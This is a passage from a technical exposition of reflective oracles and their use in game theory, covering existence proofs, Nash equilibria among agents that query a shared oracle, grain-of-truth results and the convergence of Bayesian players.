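- If M's next step is a coin flip that turns it into N with probability c and into N′ otherwise, then e′(M) = c·e(N) + (1 − c)·e(N′).
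- If M's next step is the query (K, p), and M becomes N on the answer 0 and N′ on the answer 1, then e′(M) = (1 − r(K, p))·e(N) + r(K, p)·e(N′).

The proof needs a fixed point, that is, values that the rules allow as their own update. Applying the rules repeatedly may not find one. For D, if we treat the query and the output as one step, the rules become e′ = 1 − r, with r′ equal to 1 if e is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below. Starting from (r, e) = (0, 0), the pair cycles forever through (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), never reaching the fixed point at (1/2, 1/2).

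The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, and its conditions are easier to check than they were for the reflection principle. The set of all possible values is convex and compact because each unknown can be any number from 0 to 1. At least one update is always allowed because exactly one rule applies to each unknown. The allowed updates form a convex set because each new value is either a specific number or unrestricted between 0 and 1. The last rule multiplies two unknowns, but it uses their old values, so the set of allowed updates is still convex.

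The graph is closed because the equations for e′ still hold in the limit and the rule for r′ forces an answer only under strict inequalities. The 2013 proof also uses strict inequalities to show that its graph is closed.

It remains to show that a fixed point gives a reflective oracle. We prove by induction on t that e(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps. Suppose this is true for t, and that M starts with a query and then becomes N or N′. The probability that M outputs 1 within t + 1 steps is then the average of the probabilities that N and N′ do so within t steps, weighted by the oracle's answer probabilities. That average is at most the same weighted average of e(N) and e(N′), which is e(M). The other kinds of step work the same way, and a similar argument shows that 1 − e(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 0. Letting t go to infinity gives λ(1) ≤ e(M)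 ≤ 1 − λ(0), so e(M) is the cutoff the definition requires.

The evaluations also show why the rules don't fully determine the oracle's answers about machines that never halt. If a machine alternates for ever between two states M and N, the rules require only that e(M) = e(N), so the shared value can be any number.

If the oracle could make small errors near the threshold, its answer probabilities could change smoothly with e(M), and a simpler fixed-point theorem for continuous functions would be enough. The sudden jump at the threshold makes Kakutani's theorem necessary, and it also lets an agent choose exactly the best action instead of a nearly best one. This proof, like the one for the reflection principle, doesn't show how to find the fixed point, though Leike and colleagues later constructed a limit-computable reflective oracle.

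Fallenstein and colleagues proved something slightly stronger, which will matter for games. If we choose the answers to any set of queries in advance, some oracle gives those answers and satisfies the reflective conditions for all other queries. The proof is the same, except that the chosen answers stay constant.

### Choosing an action with one query

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a program W(a) that simulates what happens if the agent takes action a. W may call the oracle and may be random. It can represent the agent's uncertainty by first drawing a hypothesis about the world. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. The agent compares actions by what each would cause, as in causal decision theory, which is one of several possible decision rules.

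If the agent estimated both expected utilities by running W many times, and W contained another agent that simulated the first, neither simulation would ever finish. Estimating the utilities with the oracle avoids this problem but can't detect ties, so an agent that kept refining its estimates until one action came out ahead would never act if the two were equally good.

Fallenstein and colleagues solve both problems with a machine E that runs W(1) and W(0) once each, obtains utilities u₁ and u₀, and outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. E's overall probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility, below 1/2 if action 0 does, and exactly 1/2 if they tie. The agent queries the oracle once, on (E, 1/2), and takes action 1 if the answer is 1 and action 0 if it is 0.

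In the paper's example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. In units of $20, the utilities are u₀ = 1 and u₁ = 0.75, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. In a tie the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then equally good, so the agent always maximises its expected utility.

With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on. It can still randomise among equally good actions in any proportions. For example, to give three tied actions probability 1/3 each, the oracle could pick either of the first two with probability 1/2, then replace that winner with the third action with probability 1/3.

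### Several agents in one game

Now let the world contain n such agents, each with two actions. The machine Eᵢ compares agent i's two actions by running the world program with each of them, together with the other agents' programs. The other agents' programs make queries about their own machines, which contain agent i. These descriptions are circular, but nothing runs forever, because each agent makes one query and then acts.

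Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies the reflective conditions for the n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). Agent i plays action 1 with the probability that the oracle answers 1 to its query. The reflective conditions require this probability to be 1 if action 1 is better against the others' strategies and 0 if action 0 is better, and they allow any value if the actions tie, which is also the definition of a best response. An oracle that satisfies the conditions for all queries exists, so the result also proves that games of this kind have equilibria.

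Consider a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. In each cell of the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: tails | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

Let heads be action 1, and let r and c be the probabilities that the row and column players choose it. The row player expects c from heads and (1 − c)/2 from tails. The column player expects 1 − r from heads and r from tails. The two comparison machines therefore output 1 with these probabilities:

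- E_row: (c − (1 − c)/2 + 1)/2 = (3c + 1)/4
- E_col: ((1 − r) − r + 1)/2 = 1 − r

The first is above 1/2 exactly when c is above 1/3, and the second exactly when r is below 1/2.

If c were above 1/3, the oracle would always answer 1 to the row player's query, so r would be 1. E_col would then output 1 with probability 0, so the column player would always choose tails and c would be 0. If c were below 1/3, r would be 0, so c would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so c = 1/3. Since the column player sometimes chooses each side, it must be indifferent between them, so r = 1/2. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability 1/2 to the query (E_row, 1/2) and with probability 1/3 to the query (E_col, 1/2). These probabilities are the players' strategies in the game's only equilibrium, in which the row player earns 1/3 on average and the column player 1/2.

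Both queries use the threshold 1/2, and both machines output 1 with probability 1/2, but the answer probabilities differ. The column player's 1/3 comes from the row player's payoffs, because it makes the row player indifferent. If the column player instead flipped its own fair coin whenever its actions tied, then at r = 1/2, c would be 1/2, so the row player would prefer heads and r would have to be 1. No pair of strategies would be consistent. The oracle provides the randomness the agents need, which depends on the whole game.

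Either player can use the oracle to find the other's probability of choosing heads to any accuracy, but not to find out which side the other will show. If the row player queries (E_col, 1/2), it gets a new random answer, independent of the one the column player acts on.

Conversely, every equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle, provided the payoffs are rational numbers that don't depend on the oracle. Given an equilibrium, the stronger existence theorem provides an oracle whose answers to the n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2) are the equilibrium's probabilities and which satisfies the reflective conditions for all other queries. Because these probabilities form an equilibrium, the oracle satisfies the conditions for those n queries too.

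When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. Suppose two people each choose one of two meeting places, and each gets 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria: both choose the first place, both choose the second, or both choose at random with equal chances. For each equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. An oracle can also produce different equilibria for two programs that describe the same game, since its queries are about programs.

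For any particular game, the relation between reflective oracles and equilibria is many-to-one, because an oracle also contains information about everything outside that game. Fallenstein had explained this in reply to a reader in 2014, but the digest by jessicata describes the relation as one-to-one. The same reader asked whether the agents would defect in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein said they would, but that this wasn't meant as a desirable feature.

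The result does not answer Nachbar's question of how players come to have compatible beliefs. In the meeting game, the two people coordinate because they use the same oracle, which selected an equilibrium before either acted. Wyeth and colleagues qualify their own later results in the same way, saying that they show equilibria arise naturally to the extent that it is natural to give the players a shared oracle.

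### From games back to oracles

Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues used Nash equilibria to construct oracles for limited sets of queries. Each set must be finite, and the machines its queries refer to may make only a bounded number of queries, all from the same set. For any such set, there is an ordinary game with finitely many players, each with two actions, whose equilibria give suitable probabilities for the oracle's answers. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find these probabilities, whereas the general existence proof provides no such algorithm.

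The difficulty arises when a machine makes the same query more than once. Let B make the query (B, 1/2) twice and output 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability s, then B outputs 1 with probability (1 − s)². This probability must equal 1/2 by the same argument as for D, so s = 1 − 1/√2, which is about 0.293.

To turn this into a game, we let a main player choose action 1 with probability s. Action 0 should have a payoff of 1/2, and action 1 should have an expected payoff of (1 − s)² = 1 − 2s + s². The s² term requires two independent samples of the main player's behaviour, but the player acts only once. The game therefore includes two copy players, who should each choose action 1 with the same probability as the main player. If the main player chooses action 1, its payoff is 1, minus 2 if the first copy chooses 1, plus 1 if both copies do, which averages to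 (1 − s)².

Each copy is paired with an opponent so that, at equilibrium, the copy chooses action 1 as often as the main player does. The copy gets a payoff of 1 if it chooses the same action as its opponent, and nothing otherwise. The opponent gets a payoff of 1 if it chooses 0 while the copy chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0, or if it chooses 1 while the copy chooses 0 and the main player chooses 1. Otherwise it gets nothing. If the copy chose 1 more often than the main player, the opponent would do best by always choosing 0. The copy would then do best by always choosing 0 too, which contradicts the assumption that it chose 1 more often. The same argument in reverse shows that the copy can't choose 1 less often. The full game has five players, and in every equilibrium the main player chooses action 1 with probability 0.293.

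In general, n queries need n(2b + 1) players if each query's machine makes at most b calls. This method doesn't cover the complete oracle, which has infinitely many queries and machines with no limit on their calls.

### What it means that players aren't special

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could treat other agents as part of its environment, without needing a list of them. A textbook game begins with a list of players, each with actions and payoffs. The paper objects that real players are ordinary physical things, no more special than "rocks or clouds".

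In the pennies game above, the row player's program compares heads with tails by running a description of the world. If we replace the column player in that description with a machine that shows heads 40% of the time, heads is worth 0.4 and tails 0.3, so the oracle always answers 1 and the row player always chooses heads. If we replace the column player with a coin glued to the table, tails up, the row player chooses tails. The row player follows the same procedure in all three cases, and its program does not need to classify anything in the world as a player. The row player randomises against the column player only because the oracle's answers there have to make its two actions equally good.

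In 1987 Binmore argued that an ordinary Turing machine can't both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game. Reflective oracles allow both by weakening what counts as perfect prediction, so that agents learn the probabilities of each other's moves but not the moves themselves.

The agent's own action is still special in the model. The agent has to know where that action enters the world, because it compares versions of W that differ only at that point. It also needs an accurate description of everything else, including the other agents' programs or the right probabilities over what they might be. The agents in the 2015 theorem have this information from the start and play only once, so they have nothing to learn. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, which announced the work, also introduced a companion paper that gives reflective oracles to predictors and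 agents that do learn. The companion paper builds versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing reasoners as powerful as themselves.

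## A class of strategies that contains its own best responses

Unlike the agents in the 2015 theorem, players who have to learn need a class of strategies that is wide enough to spread their beliefs over and that contains the best responses to those beliefs. Leike and colleagues found such a class in 2016, using one reflective oracle that all the players share. Their paper focused on players who don't know which game they are in. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, it neither constructed the class explicitly nor fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, both of which their later paper does.

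### Strategies from machines that may hang

Fix a reflective oracle O, and let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be all the probabilistic machines that can consult it. A program can generate this list by writing out every possible machine description in order. Each machine reads a history h of one player's past actions and percepts, and may then print an action or run forever.

The oracle completes each machine T into a proper strategy. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, the completed strategy takes action 1 after history h with probability q, the oracle's cutoff for T and h, and otherwise takes action 0. The class consists of the completions of all the machines on the list.

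A machine can carry out a completed strategy without running T. It finds q as accurately as it needs by the repeated halving described in the previous section, and reads its coin flips as the binary digits of a random point between 0 and 1. It takes action 1 if the point lies below q and action 0 if it lies above. Suppose the search has narrowed q to between 0.6 and 0.7. If the first coin flip places the point below 0.5, the machine can take action 1 at once. If the first two flips place it above 0.75, the machine takes action 0. Otherwise it flips more coins and asks more questions to narrow q further, and with probability one it eventually stops.

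So every strategy in the class is the direct output of some machine that practically never hangs. Conversely, completion doesn't change a machine that never hangs, because it has no lost probability to redistribute. The class therefore contains exactly the strategies that machines with access to O can carry out.

Completion also makes the class listable. No program can list all the computable strategies and nothing else, because no program can decide which programs hang. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem by including the programs that hang, but then the probabilities a hypothesis assigns to the next symbol can sum to less than one. With a reflective oracle, we can include every machine, and each still gives a strategy whose action probabilities sum to one.

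The diagonal argument fails for this list, because the diagonal strategy is on the list and its presence causes no contradiction. Let π be the strategy that in round t asks the oracle whether the completion of Tₜ takes action 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is 0 and the other action if the answer is 1. A machine with access to O can do this, so π is on the list, say as the completion of T_d. In round d, π asks about itself. The oracle must then answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, for the same reason as with the machine D in the previous section, so π takes each action with probability 1/2 in that round.

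With any reflective oracle, the class contains every computable strategy, but its other members depend on the oracle. A machine that never prints anything can have any completion, so any probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle, as Wyeth and colleagues point out. No single oracle makes every measure computable, because each oracle's class is countable.

### The environment a player faces

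The class has to satisfy three requirements, and the first concerns what a player needs to predict. Wyeth and colleagues define a game as a rule that takes one action from each player in every round and returns a private percept to each, including a reward between 0 and 1. The rule can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the players needn't face the same game in every round. For any one player, the game and the other players together form an environment, which gives the probability of the next percept after each of that player's histories.

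For example, suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, and Bob privately sees a fair coin land before the first round. If it lands heads, Bob shows heads with probability 0.9 in every round, and if it lands tails, with probability 0.3. Ann doesn't see the coin. If Bob shows heads in the first round, the probability of heads in the second is

(½ · 0.9 · 0.9 + ½ · 0.3 · 0.3) / (½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75.

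The sums run over what Ann can't see. If Ann's strategy gave her first action a probability of 0.2, the top and the bottom of the fraction would each contain an extra factor of 0.2, which would cancel. Ann's environment therefore depends on the game and on Bob's strategy, but not on hers. If it did depend on hers, "the best response to one's environment" would be a circular definition.

The general formula likewise consists of finite sums and products of the game's and the other players' probabilities, followed by one division. If the game is computable and the other players' strategies are in the class, a machine with the oracle can estimate these probabilities, and hence the result, to any accuracy for every history that has positive probability. The player's environment is therefore estimable with the oracle. A program can also construct this machine from descriptions of the game and the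 strategies.

### An optimal strategy for that environment

The class must also contain an optimal strategy for any such environment. The value of an action is the largest expected total of discounted rewards the player can get after taking it. A machine can estimate this value by looking ahead a limited number of rounds, choosing the best action at each of the player's own moves and averaging over the possible percepts. The remaining rounds can add at most the sum of their discount factors. If each round counts half as much as the one before, looking ten rounds ahead leaves out less than a thousandth of the total weight.

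Wyeth and colleagues require that a program can estimate the sum of the remaining discount factors, which is a stronger condition than being able to estimate each factor. A program that can only estimate each factor can add up more and more of them to get a total that rises towards the right value, but it cannot bound the sum of the factors it has not yet added.

The player can't detect an exact tie by estimating the two values, so after every history it compares them with a single oracle query, as in the one-shot case. The resulting strategy is optimal after every history. A machine with access to O can carry it out, so it belongs to the class.

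Every such environment also has a deterministic optimal strategy, such as one that takes action 0 in every tie. Leike and colleagues note that these strategies are typically not in the class, because a machine following one would have to recognise exact ties. The oracle provides a best response only by leaving ties unresolved.

The first two steps already extend the 2015 equilibrium result to games of any length. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own code, there are n machines that each have the descriptions of all n. Each machine writes a description of the environment the others create for it, then makes the oracle query that selects a best action. No machine runs forever, because each queries the oracle about the others instead of running them. Together they play a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium where each machine's choices are optimal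 even after histories that play never reaches.

### A mixture inside the class

Those machines don't need to learn each other's strategies, because each has the others' descriptions. A player who doesn't know the opponents' strategies needs a probability distribution over the whole class. The third requirement is that the forecast this distribution gives of an opponent's actions is itself a strategy in the class. Otherwise the first step wouldn't apply to the environment the player expects to face.

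For a strategy π, let π(h) be the product of the probabilities π gives to the actions in history h, each given what came before. The natural belief is the mixture Σ w(π)π(h), with a positive weight w(π) for each strategy. If the weights are estimable and sum to one, the mixture's next-action probabilities are estimable with the oracle, so the mixture is in the class. The 2015 paper on reflective variants of Solomonoff induction handled this case by rejection sampling, in which a machine repeatedly draws a hypothesis and uses it to generate a history until the generated history matches the real one.

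The usual simplicity weights, 2 to the power −K(π), cause more trouble. They sum to less than one, and a program can only approximate them from below, so it can also only approximate the mixture's probability for a history from below. The mixture's next-action probability is a ratio of two such numbers, and lower bounds on both give no lower bound on the ratio. For example, lower bounds of 0.2 on the numerator and 0.4 on the denominator have a ratio of 1/2, but if the denominator later rises to 0.8 and the numerator stays at 0.2, the ratio is only 1/4. The method of painting a strip of paper needs a lower bound on the ratio, so we can't use it to build a machine with these output probabilities for the oracle to complete.

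Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine Q that refers to its own completion. Let ζ be the completion of Q. After the history h, Q prints action a with probability

λ_Q(a|h) = Σ w(π) π(h) π(a|h) / ζ(h).

The number ζ(h) replaces the mixture's own probability in the ratio's denominator. Q can obtain its own code, so it can use the oracle to estimate ζ(h) from above and below. Each term of the sum then has a lower bound that rises to the term's value, and the strip method works. ζ(h) depends only on Q's completed probabilities after shorter histories, so the definition isn't circular. Q gets these probabilities by querying the oracle about itself, without running itself.

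The oracle's completion can only add to a machine's output probabilities. If ha is the history h followed by the action a, it follows that

ζ(ha) = ζ(h) · ζ(a|h)
≥ ζ(h) · λ_Q(a|h)
= ζ(h) · Σ w(π) π(h) π(a|h) / ζ(h)
= Σ w(π) π(ha)
≥ w(π) π(ha) for every strategy π in the class.

So ζ dominates every strategy in the class and is itself a member. Q's probabilities after h always fit within the strip, because they add up to Σ w(π)π(h) divided by ζ(h), which is at most 1 by the same inequality one action earlier. Before the first action, ζ is 1 and the weights sum to at most 1. The division is always possible because the class includes the strategy of flipping a fair coin, so ζ(h) is never zero.

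A toy version with only two strategies shows what happens to the lost probability. Let "always heads" have weight 1/2 and "fair coin" weight 1/4, which leaves 1/4 unassigned. In the first round, Q prints heads with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, prints tails with probability 1/8, and hangs with probability 1/4. The completed probability of heads can be anything from 5/8 to 7/8. Suppose it is 3/4. If the first action is heads, then in the second round Q prints heads with probability (1/2 + 1/16)/(3/4) = 3/4, prints tails with probability 1/12, and hangs with probability 1/6. The completed probability of two heads is therefore at least 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16, which is the probability the unscaled mixture gives. Solomonoff normalisation would have set the first probability at 5/6, keeping the ratio of heads to tails at five to one. The oracle needn't preserve that ratio, so ζ may not be a rescaled version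 of the mixture, but what follows requires only dominance.

An ordinary deterministic oracle can't do this. Kusum explains that if we allow all hypotheses that are lower semicomputable with a given deterministic oracle, that oracle can't compute the next-symbol probabilities of the best predictor for them. A stronger oracle can, but it also allows a larger class of hypotheses, and it can't compute those probabilities for the best predictor of that class.

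The 2016 paper used nearly the same construction, but for environments. It described the mixture as lower semicomputable on an oracle machine. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this description because it is unclear whether the output probabilities of every machine with a random oracle can be approximated from below with that oracle's help. Their proof needs only the completed probabilities, which the binary search finds.

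The three steps together solve the grain-of-truth problem for any computable game that the players know. Suppose each player believes that every opponent independently uses ζ. The environment each player expects is estimable with the oracle, so some best response to it lies in the class, and ζ dominates that best response because it dominates the whole class. If the players use such best responses, each player's belief therefore gives every event at least a fixed positive fraction of its true probability, and Kalai and Lehrer's condition of absolute continuity holds. It also holds if some opponents don't respond optimally, as long as their strategies are in the class.

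### Computing a reflective oracle in the limit

The original proof that reflective oracles exist set no upper limit on how uncomputable they might be. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that for each of the oracle's answers, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to it.

The program searches through finite pieces of an oracle. With all possible queries listed in order, a k-partial oracle gives an answer probability for each of the first k, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, so there are only finitely many k-partial oracles for each k. The program tests one by running each machine in those queries for k steps. When a machine consults the partial oracle on a query with answer probability r, it gets the answer 1 with probability r − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − r − 2⁻ᵏ, where negative values count as zero. Otherwise the run stops without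 output. The run also stops without output if the machine makes a query that isn't among the first k.

These rules can only lower the probabilities the test computes, so the test gives lower bounds on the probability of each output with a full oracle. The partial oracle fails if a lower bound contradicts one of its answers, for example if the lower bound on a machine's probability of printing 1 is above the threshold p but the answer at p isn't 1.

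Suppose a machine D queries the oracle on whether D prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints the opposite of the answer. Suppose also that this query is the first on the list and that D finishes within ten steps. When k is 10, the oracle's probability of answering 1 is a multiple of 1/1024. If that probability is 510/1024, D prints 1 with probability at least 1 − 510/1024 − 1/1024 = 513/1024. This is above 1/2, so the oracle should always have answered 1, and the partial oracle fails. Only 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass. As k grows, the passing values approach 1/2.

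The program starts with k = 1 and repeatedly tries to extend a partial oracle by one query, changing the earlier answers by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes the test, it backtracks. The search can't run out of options, because some reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers more and more finely gives an infinite path of partial oracles that pass. At each level the program has only finitely many options to reject, so its choice at that level eventually stops changing.

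We also have to show that the path's limit is reflective. If a machine prints 1 with probability above p when it uses the limiting oracle, the lower bounds must exceed p from some k onwards, and from then on the test forces the answer 1. This requires that the lower bounds never fall as k increases. The margin in the 2016 paper is half as wide, which is not quite enough to guarantee this. An answer of 1/2 at k = 1 may become 1/4 at k = 2, and with the narrower margin a machine would get the answer 1 with probability 1/4 at k = 1 but only 1/8 at k = 2. Wyeth and colleagues repair the step by using the wider margin.

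Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, but it relies on the fixed-point theorem to show that the search never runs out of options. An observer cannot tell when the program has finished revising a given answer, so the answer is not guaranteed to be accurate at any particular time. With this oracle, every strategy in the class, including ζ and the best responses to it, has limit-computable probabilities.

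The result also clarifies how reflective oracles differ from halting oracles. No single program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to decide whether other programs halt. If one could, it would also work with the limit-computable oracle. Deciding halting is enough to compute any limit-computable number to a chosen accuracy, so a machine could compute the oracle's answer about itself, instead of querying it, and do the opposite with certainty. The oracle's answer about that machine would then be wrong, which is impossible for a reflective oracle. Particular reflective oracles may still contain information about halting. For instance, an oracle could treat a machine that never prints anything as if it printed the sequence that records which programs halt.

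### More than two symbols

The 2016 definition covers only machines that print 0 or 1. Players with more than two actions can encode them in binary, but then the algorithms have to work bit by bit. Wyeth and colleagues extend reflective oracles to any finite alphabet. Each query now includes a symbol, and the oracle has a cutoff for each symbol. Each cutoff must be at least the probability that the machine prints that symbol, and the cutoffs must sum to one.

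The looser definition used in 2016, which lets the oracle answer arbitrarily throughout the range left open by lost probability, doesn't guarantee such a sum. For example, if a machine never prints anything and the oracle answers every query about it with a fair coin flip, each step of the binary search goes up or down at random, and the search can end anywhere between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues define the completed probability of the symbol 1 as the average of these end points, here 1/2, and give the rest to 0, so with two symbols the probabilities always sum to 1.

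With three symbols, we would have to search for each symbol's probability separately. If the oracle always answered 1 about a machine that never prints anything, all three searches would end at 1, and the "probabilities" would add up to three. We could set the last probability to whatever remains after the others, but here the first two already add up to more than one. The stricter definition avoids this by making the sum part of the requirement.

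The existence proof needs only a small change. The oracle's evaluation of a machine becomes a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, instead of a single number between 0 and 1. An average of such lists is another such list, so the update rules from the 2015 proof still make sense and Kakutani's theorem still applies. In the search for a limit-computable oracle, partial oracles must satisfy extra conditions. For each machine and symbol, the answers can't rise as the threshold rises, and at most one may be random. The upper bounds on the cutoffs must also sum to at least one, and the lower bounds to at most one.

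Different machines may also be meant to print different kinds of symbols. One player may choose between heads and tails and another among rock, paper and scissors, while the game prints percepts. If we put all these symbols in one alphabet, the oracle might complete the first player's strategy by giving some probability to "rock". If we used a separate oracle for each kind of symbol, each would have to answer questions about machines that consult the others, so we couldn't build them one at a time.

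Wyeth and colleagues instead give each symbol a type and require the cutoffs to sum to one within each type. The type of the symbol in a query specifies the expected kind of output, and printing a symbol of the wrong type counts as hanging. The existence proof again needs almost no change. With typed oracles, environments can be completed as well as strategies, which also makes it possible to have a listable class of environments, as players who don't know the game need.

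### Nachbar's purity condition

Nachbar's theorem shows that four properties cannot all hold in games such as matching pennies. This class has three of them, so it must lack the fourth, purity. Players can learn to predict any strategies in the class, because ζ dominates them all. The class satisfies caution and symmetry, because it contains every computable modification of its members. It satisfies consistency, because it contains exact best responses.

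Purity would require the class to contain a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the diagonal strategy π gives a probability above some fixed ξ > 0. Any deterministic strategy in the class is the completion of some Tₜ, and in round t, π queries the oracle about that strategy. The strategy takes one action with probability 1, so the oracle's answer is certain and π always takes the other action. The deterministic strategy therefore takes an action in round t to which π gives probability zero. This holds for every t, so no deterministic strategy in the class meets the requirement for any ξ > 0.

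With ordinary programs, we could remove the randomness from a strategy by estimating its probability of heads and showing heads if the estimate is above one half. This doesn't always work with a reflective oracle, because the estimate can itself be random when the true probability is one half.

Nachbar's evil-twin argument still applies to the deterministic strategies in the class, so none of them is a best response to ζ in matching pennies. Every best response in the class must randomise, and a best response can randomise only when two actions have exactly equal values. A player who broke these ties in some fixed way would also respond optimally, but that strategy would lie outside the class, and the opponent might never learn to predict it.

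This is a real answer to Nachbar's theorem, which requires only that at least one of the four conditions fail. The class gives up purity, which seems the least important condition for learning, and keeps the other three in full. Purity is still a reasonable requirement, because it holds for the usual classes of strategies with limited complexity, including the computable ones. It fails here because the players rely on an oracle whose random answers no machine in the class can replace with deterministic ones. Someone who thinks players have only ordinary programs and private coins can accept the construction and still regard Nachbar's problem as unsolved for such players.

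### Foster and Young's random payoffs

Foster and Young's theorem raises a different difficulty. Rational players randomise only between actions that tie exactly, and such ties have probability zero under the theorem's random payoffs.

Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. First, the class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being computable. The disturbed games therefore almost always fall outside the theorem about computable games.

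Second, the oracle can make ties exact. In Foster and Young's proof, the forecasts don't depend on the private payoffs, so a forecast would make two actions equally good only by coincidence. With a reflective oracle, the forecasts depend on how the oracle completes the machines that hang. In the toy mixture above, the first forecast of heads could be any number from 5/8 to 7/8. A reflective oracle has to be consistent about all machines at once, including those that choose best responses in a given game, and this consistency can require the forecasts that make the players indifferent.

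The two replies depend on each other. Suppose players care only about the current round and the oracle is fixed before the payoffs are drawn. Each history then produces one forecast. For a player with given payoffs for tails, that forecast produces indifference for at most one value of the payoffs for heads. There are only countably many histories, which is enough to produce ties for every computable choice of payoffs but not for every real-valued choice. If the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, Foster and Young's argument applies to these players as well, and ties have probability zero however the oracle completes its machines.

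So the construction avoids Foster and Young's conclusion by changing the setting, and doesn't refute it in their own. How much this matters depends on what the random payoffs stand for. If they stand for payoffs that people or programs might write down, restricting them to computable numbers loses nothing. Rounding every payoff to a hundred decimal places, for example, would bring the game back within the class. If the random payoffs are meant to test whether equilibrium depends on perfect ties, then in this class it does, because the players need to be exactly indifferent and rely on the oracle to make them so.

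## What Bayesian and sampling players converge to

The class of strategies in the previous section contains best responses to beliefs spread over the whole class, but this doesn't settle how players with such beliefs end up behaving. Three easily confused theorems address this question, and all three assume that the players share one reflective oracle. In the table, an ε-best response is a strategy whose expected payoff is within ε of the best possible, given what the other players do.

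| What players know at the start | How they act | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's programs | Best response to those programs | An exact equilibrium from the first round |
| The game, which repeats every round | Best response to a belief about the others | Play eventually resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other players | Thompson sampling | The probability that each strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1 |

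### Players who know each other's programs

The previous section outlined how the recursion theorem gives n machines that play best responses to one another. Wyeth and colleagues start with a program B that takes the code of a game and of n machines and writes the code of player i's best response to the other machines. A single machine T can then play every role. T obtains its own code and uses it to write the code of T₁, …, Tₙ, where Tⱼ is T with the player number fixed at j. T then passes this code to B and runs the best response that B returns.

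The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which rules out empty threats. Suppose a new shop can enter a town or stay away, and if it enters, the old shop either shares the market or starts a price war. The payoffs to the new and old shops are 1/2 and 1 if the new shop stays away, 3/4 and 1/2 if they share, and 0 and 0 in a war. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the new shop stays away because the old shop would respond to entry with a war, although a war would hurt the old shop too. With the machines above, the old shop's query after an entry compares 1/2 from sharing with 0 from a war, so the oracle's answer always leads it to share. The new shop's query therefore compares 3/4 from entering with 1/2 from staying away, and the new shop enters.

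In this example the history contains everything that matters, so the old shop can work out its payoffs even after a move it thought impossible. With private information, a player has to infer what it can't see, which means dividing by the probability of what it has seen, and that probability may be zero. Wyeth and colleagues define environments only after histories with positive probability, so the claim of subgame perfection seems to need an extra rule for games with hidden moves.

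### Bayesian players in a known repeated game

Suppose the players know the game, which is the same in every round, but not each other's strategies. In 2016 Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" that, with probability one, there is a time after which every Bayesian player's strategy is an ε-best response. They added that each player must know that the others are Bayesian.

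They gave no detailed proof, and Wyeth and colleagues later corrected the added condition, since no player has to know how the others choose. In their own proof, every player uses the dominant mixture ζ as its belief about each opponent, which satisfies Kalai and Lehrer's condition, as the previous section explained. With probability one, play then eventually comes close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε > 0.

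This conclusion is about play, and it is weaker than the 2016 statement, which is false as worded. For example, suppose Ann and Bob play the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the section on game theory, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2, a lone defector gets 4, and the discount factor is 0.6. Ann is 99% sure that Bob cooperates until she defects and then never forgives her. Bob is 99% sure that if Ann ever defected, she would go back to cooperating as long as he kept cooperating, so he would forgive her. He also expects her to punish any defection by him forever. Each spreads the remaining 1% over the whole class, so both beliefs dominate every strategy in it.

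Ann expects about 5 from cooperating and about 4 from defecting, so she always cooperates, and so does Bob. If she defected once and then cooperated again, she would actually get 4 + 0.6 · 5 = 7. Her strategy therefore always earns at least 2 less than the best response, and she never sees evidence that would correct her mistake. The play still looks like an equilibrium, as in the earlier example of two players with mistaken fears.

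### When exploring looks too dangerous

Players who don't know the game treat everything outside themselves, including any opponents, as a single unknown environment. Their prior covers all the environments that machines with the oracle can generate, after the oracle has filled in any lost probability. If the game is computable and the opponents' strategies are in the class from the previous section, the player's true environment is one of these, so the prior contains a grain of truth, but this is no longer enough.

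Consider a player with two actions, left and right, who measures value as a discounted average reward per round. Left always gives a reward of 0.5. The player assigns probability 0.4 to right always giving 1, and probability 0.6 to right being a trap that makes every reward from then on 0. Going left has value 0.5 and going right has value 0.4, so the player goes left. This reveals nothing about right, so the player's beliefs stay the same and the player goes left in every round. If right is safe, the player gets 0.5 less per round than right would give, forever, despite having assigned the truth a probability of 0.4.

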